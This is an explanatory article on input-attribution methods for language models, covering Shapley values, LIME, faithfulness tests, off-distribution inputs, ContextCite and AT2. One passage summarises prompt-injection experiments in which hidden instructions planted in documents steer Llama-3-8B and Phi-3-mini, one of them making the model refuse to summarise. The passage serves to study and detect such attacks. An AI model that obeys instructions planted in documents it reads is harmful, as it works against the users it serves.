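# Explaining language model outputs by changing their inputs: faithfulness and the problem of off-distribution text

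## Explaining an output by changing the input

Input attribution techniques explain a language model's output by scoring parts of its input. If a model classifies a film review as positive, an attribution gives each word in the review a score, and a high score means the word contributed a lot to that classification. Many of these techniques remove or rewrite part of the text, run the model again and treat the change in output as the contribution of that part. But text with a piece missing is often odd, and the model's output can change because of that oddness as well as because of the missing piece.

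Mathematically, a language model is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, write out with the chain rule:

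$$P(r \mid x) = P(r_1 \mid x) \times P(r_2 \mid x, r_1) \times \dots \times P(r_m \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{m-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the tokens of the reply. A classifier built on a language model instead returns one probability for each of a few labels. Below, $f(x)$ stands for whichever of these probabilities is being explained.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, describes the most common form of attribution as a list of real numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per input token, where $a_i$ estimates how important token $i$ was to the prediction. Attribution can also score sentences or whole documents. When a model generates a reply, the input for the tenth token includes the nine before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language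 Models Using Attribution Graphs*, therefore score every earlier token, including those the model generated. They criticise methods that keep only the prompt's direct effects, because these methods miss the prompt's indirect effect when it leads the model to write an intermediate result that then determines the answer.

Some attribution methods need no altered text, such as those that use gradients (how fast the output changes as the numbers encoding a token change), but many do. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods, for images and tables as well as text, that simulate removing part of the input. They define each method by three choices: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements as a score. They trace the underlying logic to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which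 compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance.

### Setting a value and observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the causal claim in these methods a precise form. In *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013, first presented in 1995), Galles and Pearl explain it with a garden sprinkler. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, and rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on by hand can infer neither. Pearl writes the second case as do(sprinkler = on). To compute its effects, one replaces the equation through which the season controlled the sprinkler with the constant "on" and leaves every other equation unchanged.

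Words in a review are correlated, much as rain and sprinklers are. Reviews that contain "not" differ from reviews that lack it in length, tone and many other ways, so comparing the model's average output on the two groups would mix the effect of "not" with the effects of those other differences. In an input intervention, the experimenter avoids this by taking one review, setting one part of it to a chosen value, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. This is easy to do exactly with a computer program, because changing the fourth word doesn't force the fifth to change.

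The experimenter changes only the input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that, for models in general, the intervention changes the values fed to the model, not the things in the world that those values represent. Deleting "not" from a film review, for example, doesn't change the film or the reviewer's opinion of it.

### From altered texts to scores

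The simplest score is leave-one-out. Remove part $i$, keep everything else, and record the fall in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A text of $n$ parts needs $n + 1$ runs of the model. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the review "The film was not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Score of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
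| The film was not bad | 0.80 | |
| The film was bad | 0.05 | "not": 0.75 |
| The film was not | 0.45 | "bad": 0.35 |
| The film not bad | 0.70 | "was": 0.10 |

The 0.75 for "not" is easy to interpret because it measures how much the classifier's output changes between two sentences that anybody might write. The other two scores are harder to interpret because "The film was not" is incomplete and "The film not bad" is ungrammatical. The 0.35 for "bad" may reflect the loss of the information in that word, or some of it may arise because truncated sentences push the classifier towards an even split. The 0.10 for "was", a word with hardly any opinion in it, could be entirely due to the bad grammar. These four numbers are not enough to determine which explanations are right.

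A second weakness of leave-one-out is that it treats the parts of the input as independent, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*. If a review calls a film "superb" twice, deleting either "superb" changes the output little because the other remains. Both therefore get scores near zero, even though together they determined the output.

The Shapley value deals with this by trying each part in every possible company. It comes from game theory, and Chen and colleagues introduce it with a firm whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and average the differences with suitable weights. For text, the employees are the $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ remain:

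$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all parts, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. In the film example, "The film was" stays fixed, the two parts are "not" and "bad", and we invent one more number, an output of 0.50 for "The film was" alone. The two words can be added in either order. Adding "not" first changes the output from 0.50 to 0.45, and adding "not" after "bad" changes the output from 0.05 to 0.80, so the Shapley value of "not" is the average of −0.05 and 0.75, which is 0.35. For "bad", the two changes are −0.45 and 0.35, which average to −0.05. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the outputs for "The film was" and "The film was not bad".

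For the same model and the same review, "bad" gets a clearly positive score from leave-one-out but a slightly negative Shapley value. Neither score is a mistake. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "bad" in the sentence as written, where "not" turns it into praise, while the Shapley value also counts the effect of "bad" without "not". This requires many more texts, because there are $2^n$ ways to keep or drop $n$ parts, which is 32 for a five-word sentence and over a million for a prompt of twenty sentences. Most of the 32 are fragments like "film bad" or "The was", so the Shapley value depends on strange text much more than leave-one-out does.

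Nobody runs all million. A cheaper approach samples some of the altered texts and fits a simple model to the results. The best-known version is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) shows how it works on prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences. The method draws random lists $m$ of ones and zeros, with one entry per sentence, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. It joins up the surviving sentences, runs the model on each shortened prompt to get an output $y$, and then looks for the coefficients that best predict the outputs from the lists:

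$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_k \pi_k \Bigl(y_k - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i m_i^{(k)}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for prompts closer to the original, and the last term pushes small coefficients to zero. Each $\beta_i$ is the score of sentence $i$.

KernelSHAP uses a similar regression to estimate Shapley values. It weights each altered text that keeps $s$ of the $n$ parts by $(n-1) / \bigl[\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)\bigr]$, and it forces the fit to be exact for the full text and for the text with everything removed. The coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression uses all $2^n$ texts, and are estimates when it uses only a sample.

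A linear fit can still describe the model poorly. An unweighted fit to the four texts with and without "not" and "bad" again gives the coefficients 0.35 and −0.05. But the fitted formula is off by 0.20 on all four texts (for the full review, it predicts 0.60 where the classifier gave 0.80), because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that "not" reverses "bad".

Open-ended replies are also harder to explain, because the output could be any text and each altered prompt would need a new reply. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids generating these new replies by fitting the regression to probabilities from an open-source stand-in model. The scores then depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the model that wrote the original reply.

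### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Several methods can give different scores for the same word, so we need a test to choose between them. Asking people which explanation looks right is not a suitable test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would trust the highlighted content words more, so they would follow the model's advice at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating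 faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies and so will be unfaithful somewhere, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

The usual tests of faithfulness go back to removing text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined two of them. Let $h$ be the highlighted text, meaning the parts with the highest scores. Then

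$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus h)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(h)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls when the highlighted text is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures the fall when only the highlighted text is kept. A low value is good here because it means the highlights alone nearly reproduce the original confidence. DeYoung and colleagues set the amount of highlighted text to the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked in each dataset. They also averaged the measures over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

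In the film example, highlighting "not" alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Highlighting both "not" and "bad" gives only 0.30, even though deleting both words removes more of the evidence, because the remaining text, "The film was", scores 0.50. If "not bad" by itself scores 0.78 (another invented figure), the sufficiency of the pair is 0.02, which is close to perfect.

ERASER's results on film reviews show that one method can give more plausible explanations while another scores higher on a measure of faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with scores taken from attention, the weights that a model uses when it combines information from different tokens. The attention scores agreed better with the words that people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, with random scores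 at 0.058. On other datasets in the benchmark, LIME did better on both measures.

LIME's success is partly circular, however. LIME selects words whose removal lowers the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness measures how much removing the selected words lowers that confidence. If the model handles broken text badly, the method and its test can agree because they share the same error. Sun also cautions that these tests may shift the distribution of inputs or remove useful context along with the highlighted words, and recommends treating them as specific diagnostics alongside other properties of an explanation.

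### What goes in the gap

All the formulas above contain a text with something removed, and none of them says what removal means. A model has to receive some input, and there are several ways to supply it. The rule for what stands in for the removed text is the replacement method. For "not" in the film review, the main options look like this:

| Replacement method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
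| Deletion | "The film was bad", with "bad" one position earlier than before |
| Mask token | A special placeholder token between "was" and "bad" |
| Zeroed embedding | A row of zeros in place of the numbers that normally encode "not" |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, with the other positions unable to draw on "not" |
| Random text | An unrelated word, as in "The film was seven bad" |
| Model-written text | A word that a language model rates as likely there, as in "The film was really bad" |

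Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five of these, leaving out only random text. Bau Lab's university teaching notes, *Week 7*, list random text as a possible baseline for attribution and warn that the choice of baseline can greatly change the scores.

Each option has side effects. Deleting a word shifts every later token, and a model that uses word positions may respond to the shift. A placeholder keeps the positions intact, but whether it is meaningful to the model depends on whether it appeared in training. Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged but alters the model's internal computation. Model-written text reads naturally, but it adds its own meaning. Replacing "not" to get "The film was really bad" measures the effect of "not" relative to "really" rather than relative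 to no word at all.

One remedy is to average over many replacements. Shilpika and colleagues average over the entire vocabulary. To score a prompt token, they divide the probability of the reply given the full prompt by its average probability when any token could fill that position, then take the logarithm. The average weights each token by how probable the model makes it given the rest of the prompt. Because the weights depend on the surrounding words, this is a conditional average, the mean output when some inputs are fixed and the others take values that naturally occur with them. For the blank in "The film was ___ bad", it would favour words like "so", "really" and "not". An interventional average draws replacements without regard to the fixed words, so "of" and "seven" appear as often as they do in text generally. Chen and colleagues report that these two averages are by far the most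 common ways to remove inputs when computing Shapley values. Applying Pearl's do-operator to a model's inputs provably gives the interventional average.

### Two ways for a text to be strange

Researchers call an altered input off-distribution, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike the inputs a model normally receives. Hase and colleagues use the term for inputs that do not come from the distribution of the model's training data, or of its fine-tuning data if it was trained further on a particular task. Others use it for inputs unlike those the model receives when deployed.

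A text can resemble a model's training data but not the text the model receives in use, or the reverse. A model trained on web pages has probably seen many phrases like "Film not bad", which hurried people type on the internet, but it would never receive one in a tool that only processes court judgments. Conversely, a company may give its model reports every day in a format that did not exist when training ended. A model may never have learned to handle text unlike its training data, so its output could be close to arbitrary. If the text is instead unlike anything the model receives in use, the output may be sensible but provide little evidence about the behaviour that a user cares about.

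Zhao and colleagues report that methods that alter the input tend to produce off-distribution data, and that models can stay highly confident even when removing words has left only nonsense. The size of the change in output therefore may not reflect how important a removed word was.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a number like the 0.35 for "bad". Some consider it correct because the same program ran on two inputs that differed by one word, and its output fell by 0.35. Others argue that the number combines the contribution of "bad" with the effect of giving the model a sentence that stops halfway, and that only the contribution of "bad" explains the output on the original review. This second group disagrees about how to fix the problem. Options include allowing only realistic edits, training models on text with gaps, and having the model write the replacement itself.

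## The view that any input is a fair test of the model

Some researchers consider strange inputs a fair test of a model. A model is a program that returns an output for every possible input, so its output for "The film not bad" is as much a fact about it as its output for "The film was not bad". To learn how a word affects the output, these researchers would change the word and run the model again, even if no person would write the resulting text.

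### Features of the world and values fed to the program

The causal argument for this view grew out of a dispute about software. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular method and package for estimating Shapley values. Their theory used the conditional average to remove features, which takes account of the features that remain. Because this average is hard to compute, the software approximated it with the interventional average, and other researchers then looked for better approximations. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that this search was misguided because the interventional average was the right one to use, not the conditional average.

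They distinguish the real features from the model's inputs, which usually have the same values. For example, a model might use age and income to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. People's ages and incomes are correlated, but the model receives only two numbers that somebody copied from a form, and those numbers alone cause its output.

Let $\tilde{X}_1, \dots, \tilde{X}_n$ be the features of the person and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ the inputs to the program. Normally $X_j = \tilde{X}_j$ for every $j$. An experimenter who sets the inputs in a set $S$ to chosen values $x_S$ cuts the link between those inputs and the person. The remaining inputs, $X_{\bar{S}}$, still receive the features of whichever applicant comes next. They keep their correlations with each other but lose any correlation with the inputs in $S$, so they follow their ordinary distribution. In Pearl's notation, with $Y$ for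 the output:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional average. The conditional average, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, is instead the expected output after learning that an applicant has the values $x_S$. The only causal knowledge the derivation needs is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter whether age affects income in the real world.

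In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) worked out that, for a model with two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two sets of scores. One set would be right if the first feature caused the second, and the other would be right if the second caused the first. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation in both directions.

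The two averages agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so the choice of average matters for text.

### A score for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a tiny model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1. In the data, half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. To explain the model's output at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, we need $v(S)$, the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are fixed at 1.

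| Fixed inputs | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only when $x_2$ alone is fixed. Someone who learns that $x_2$ is 1 can infer that $x_1$ is also 1, so the conditional average is 1. Someone who sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ without regard to it gets $x_1 = 0$ half the time, so the interventional average is 1/2. Averaging the effect of adding $x_2$ before $x_1$ and after it gives its Shapley value:

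$$\text{conditional: } \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

$$\text{interventional: } \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0$$

The same calculation for $x_1$ gives 1/4 with the conditional average and 1/2 with the interventional one. Either way, the two scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2. But the conditional average gives the same score to the input that determines the output and an input that the program doesn't use.

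This does not contradict the theorem that people often use to justify the Shapley value. The theorem is that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that meets certain conditions, one of which is that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the theorem applies to the function $v$, which depends on the rule for removing features as well as on the model. Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$. Researchers have used several versions of $v$, each with its own "unique" Shapley value, and these values can differ a lot for the same model and input.

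Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model of disease progression used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features. In an audit for discrimination, such a score could persuade someone that a model relies on a feature it doesn't use. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data also gave all ten features the same conditional score, because no two patients then shared an exact value and fixing any one feature left only the patient in question. Text has this problem without added noise, because few sentences in a long prompt occur word for word anywhere else.

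Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it adds little. They used linear models and took the true contribution of input $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional scores came closer to this than the conditional scores, on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. But for a linear model, the interventional Shapley value equals this formula, so someone who rejects the interventional average has no reason to accept the formula as the true contribution. The argument from the unused feature is much stronger because it requires only that a feature the program ignores should score zero.

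It doesn't settle what should replace a removed feature, though. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take replacements from one fixed reference input, a method they call Baseline Shapley. This is also a form of intervention and also gives unused features a score of zero. Replacing a word with a mask token works the same way.

The choice of reference affects the scores even in very simple models. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Let $x_1$ be 2 with probability $p$, and $x_2$ be 2 with probability $q$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, averaging gives $x_1$ a score of $1 - p$ and $x_2$ a score of $1 - q$. Sundararajan and Najmi object that two inputs with equal values and identical roles in the formula should get equal scores. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and the rarer value contributes more to that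 difference. Both positions are coherent, since Sundararajan and Najmi compare the input with a fixed reference, while Janzing and colleagues compare it with the typical case. Anyone who reports a word's score therefore has to state the reference used.

### Models that natural data cannot tell apart

The example with $f = x_1$ also supports the stronger claim that natural inputs are sometimes not enough. Suppose a second model computes $f = x_2$. The two features are always equal in the data, so both models give the same output on every natural input. Someone could find out which model they have only by running it on an unnatural input such as (1, 0), and a single run would be enough.

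Conditional scores cannot separate the two models either, because the conditional average uses only the model's outputs on inputs that occur. Two models that agree on all of those always get identical conditional scores, however differently they work. Four models illustrate this:

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Conditional scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1) | Interventional scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1) |
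|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1 if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The interventional scores separate the first two models from each other and from the rest. They don't separate the last two, even though the raw outputs of those models differ at (1, 0). Averaging several runs into one score per feature loses some information.

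In an invented example, the word "urgent" and a red code in the header always appear together on a hospital's most pressing referral letters, and never on other letters. A model that sorts the letters could rely on the word, the code or both, and its results on past letters would be the same in each case. If the hospital drops the code next year, a model that relied on it will start to fail. The staff could find this out in advance by testing the model on a letter with the word but no code, although nobody has ever sent such a letter.

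Such ambiguity could be common. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another. For a collinear pair, the ranking is effectively a coin flip. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. Someone who wants to understand one model might prefer not to average, because that model does use one feature or the other, and an intervention can show which.

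Critics reply that a difference which never appears on real inputs may not be worth explaining, and that attackers can exploit scores which depend on unnatural inputs. They add that both averages may be useful, the interventional one for explaining the model and the conditional one for explaining the data. Rozenfeld, who favours intervening, accepts that it can force a model to extrapolate to cases far from its training data. If the features are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, interventional averaging will produce drivers under 16. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical difficulty that better data or better models can reduce, but considers the conditional average wrong in principle. Rozenfeld seems right about what causes the output, but this leaves open how much anyone learns from a model's output on such unrealistic cases.

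### ContextCite: deleting random halves of a prompt

Language models are a good test of this view because prompts can be long and most ways of cutting them produce text that nobody would write. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, studied which parts of a prompt cause a model to make a particular statement, for instance when a chatbot answers a question using retrieved articles. This differs from finding passages that support the statement. If a model gets a fact wrong by misreading a sentence, that sentence caused the error even though no passage supports the false statement.

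ContextCite splits the supplied material into $d$ sentences and keeps or deletes each one at random, with equal chance. It joins up the surviving sentences, leaves the question alone and records the probability $p$ that the model now gives to its original statement. It repeats this with new random deletions, then fits a linear model:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i m_i$$

As in LIME, $m_i$ marks whether sentence $i$ stays, $w_i$ is that sentence's score, and a penalty pushes small weights to zero. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits a linear formula better than $p$ because it can take any value. Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts all shortened prompts equally in the fit, however little of the original remains. Its scores therefore describe how the model behaves on prompts with about half their sentences missing, rather than on prompts close to the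 original.

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica comes with 98 sentences of context. There are $2^{98}$ ways to shorten that context, but 32 runs were enough for a good fit because few sentences matter to any one statement. Here two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects. When only $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs required grows at most in proportion to $k \log d$, so a much longer article needs only a few more runs.

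Cohen-Wang and colleagues test how well the scores predict the effects of new deletions. For each new shortened prompt, they add up the scores of the remaining sentences. They then compare the order of these sums with the order of the model's actual probabilities, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders match exactly. In a second test, they delete the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the statement falls.

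They ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and sentence similarity. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out also needs far more computation for long texts such as the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences.

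These results show that the model responds regularly to deletion. If strange prompts produced arbitrary outputs, a sum of 98 weights fitted to 32 runs could not predict the effects of new deletions. But the method would also pass this test if the model were responding regularly to the strangeness of the prompts. The method and the test both delete sentences, so they can share an error, as LIME and comprehensiveness can.

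Cases where the experimenters planted the cause themselves provide more independent evidence. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that a model reading the document will follow the instruction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and checked whether ContextCite gave them the highest score. An attack on Llama-3-8B that used an optimised string of odd characters worked in 91 of 100 test cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of 22 optimised ones.

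One of the failures supports the method, because the score identified a cause that the experimenters had not expected. They inserted a string into an article about Tupper Lake in New York to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it, and the model refused. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. When the experimenters removed the planted string, the model still refused.

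Planted instructions are easy targets, however, because each has a large effect on its own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several cases that are harder:

- Repeated information defeats a sum of separate weights, much as the repeated "superb" defeated leave-one-out.
- If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first, so it may get no source in the prompt even though the prompt gave the date of birth.
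- A deletion can change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie turns "He" into John.

The pronoun example shows why an exact intervention isn't enough. The experimenter deletes one sentence and changes nothing else, yet the reader, human or machine, loses one fact and gains a false one. The experiment correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but this differs from the effect of losing the information about Charlie. Words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, their predictions on new deletions were less accurate, and they suggest these dependencies as one possible reason.

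### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs to explain one response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to predict the effect of removing text without removing anything from the prompt in question. Language models contain many attention heads, components that each give weights to earlier tokens while the model writes the next one. Some heads put their weight on text that matters to the answer, and others put it on seemingly unrelated text, which may explain why a plain average over heads is unreliable. The new method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

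$$\text{score of source } i = \sum_{h} \theta_h A_{h,i}$$

$A_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to source $i$ while the model writes the statement, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient for that head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients by removing random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new prompt takes less than half the time of a single run.

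They tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. It performed about as well as linear models fitted to many ablations of the prompt being explained. It still worked when trained on examples from a general collection instead of the task at hand. AT2 also did well on the two datasets where the text to score included the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

This supports the case for free intervention in a way that ContextCite could not, because AT2's scores come from a run on the complete, natural prompt. If the effects of removal were mostly a reaction to strange text, attention weights from the intact prompt should predict them badly. However, AT2 removes a source by blocking attention to its tokens, so the method itself creates some link between a head's attention weights and the effect of blocking them. The result is weaker evidence about deletion, which changes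 the text itself. Attention weights also miss interactions between tokens, so AT2 does not solve the problem of repeated information.

### What the scores alone cannot reveal

Another objection is that even if strange inputs are a fair test of the model, the attribution scores may not show how it behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behavior. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

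The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, such as its average output. A method is linear if the scores it gives the sum of two models are the sums of the scores it gives each model. The theorems also assume that the inputs vary continuously and that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

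Bilodeau and colleagues consider, among other questions, how income affects a model's prediction about a loan. In an invented example, suppose income is the only feature and runs from 0 to 1, with applicants spread evenly, and consider an applicant at 0.75. In model A, the predicted probability of repayment equals income. In model B, it is 0 up to an income of 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at an income of 0.5, and then falls steadily to 0.5 at an income of 1. Both models give this applicant a probability of 0.75, and both have an average output of 0.5, so by completeness the score of income is 0.25 in both. A small rise in income would increase the applicant's predicted probability in model A and reduce it in model B, but someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model it came from.

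The score depends on the model's outputs across the whole range of incomes, but the question is about what happens near 0.75. In a rich class of models, outputs far from the applicant can vary in ways that keep the score from revealing what happens nearby. By linearity, the same construction works for models that add up separate functions of many features.

Strictly speaking, the theorems don't apply to ContextCite. Its inputs are lists of kept and deleted sentences, which are not continuous. Its penalty makes the fit non-linear, and nothing forces its scores to add up to a fixed total. But a similar ambiguity arises with deleted text. Recall the film review, where "not" had a Shapley value of 0.35 and "bad" had −0.05, and where an unweighted linear fit gave the same two numbers. A second invented classifier gets exactly the same scores:

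| Text | First classifier | Second classifier | Sum of scores of the words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was not bad | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| The film was not | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| The film was | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The film was bad | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The word "bad" has the same score in both classifiers, but deleting it from the full review lowers the first classifier's output by 0.35 and raises the second's by 0.05, so the scores alone cannot show even whether a deletion will raise or lower the output.

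ContextCite's prediction test can distinguish these cases. For the second classifier, the sums of scores put the four texts in the right order, which gives a rank correlation of 1. For the first classifier, where "not" reverses "bad", the correlation is 0.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend that users run this kind of check by setting aside a few shortened prompts and seeing whether the scores predict the results. A user who does this knows more than the person in the theorems, who has only the scores.

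A low correlation in this check suggests that the scores are misleading, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. A high correlation describes the average over random deletions, so the scores can still give a bad prediction for the one deletion the user cares about. Testing deletions also provides no information about other changes, such as replacing "not" with "hardly".

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a concrete question first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They proved that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their theorems are therefore a reason to intervene more, rather than to reduce a model's behaviour to one number per feature. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help the applicant at 0.75 can enter 0.76 and compare the outputs.

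## The view that only realistic inputs are a fair test

The usual way of computing Shapley values can involve running a model on absurd inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, which has one column for marital status and another for family relationship. If the method fixes "never married" and draws the other column from a random person, it will sometimes draw "husband". The model then predicts the income of a husband who has never married, and that prediction is used to explain a real person's result.

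Some researchers reject explanations that rely on impossible inputs, because training adjusts a model's outputs only on natural data. The model's output for an impossible record is a by-product that nobody checked and no user will see. These researchers would explain a real prediction using only inputs that could occur. They also accept that two models that agree on every natural input should get the same explanation, which the previous view rejects.

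### Drawing missing values from similar cases

The conditional average puts this into practice. When it serves as $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, researchers call it the conditional value function:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \sum_{x'_{\bar S}} p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Once "never married" is fixed, "husband" has probability zero and drops out of the sum. But nobody knows the probabilities $p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$. With ten yes-or-no features, one can estimate them from matching records in the data, but with many features or many possible values, too few records match.

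Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, developed two ways around this. One trains a generative model to fill in missing values. The other trains a model, $g$, that receives only $x_S$ and predicts the output of the model being explained on the full record. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained $g$ returns $v(S)$ in a single run. They tested both on survey data about drug use, where they could compute the right answer. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436, compared with 0.0441 for $g$, 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for the interventional average.

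However, $g$ is trained on a finite dataset. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the best fit to that dataset is the average over its matching records. If $g$ is flexible enough to reach this fit, the method has the same problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found in the diabetes data, where every feature got the same score because no two patients matched.

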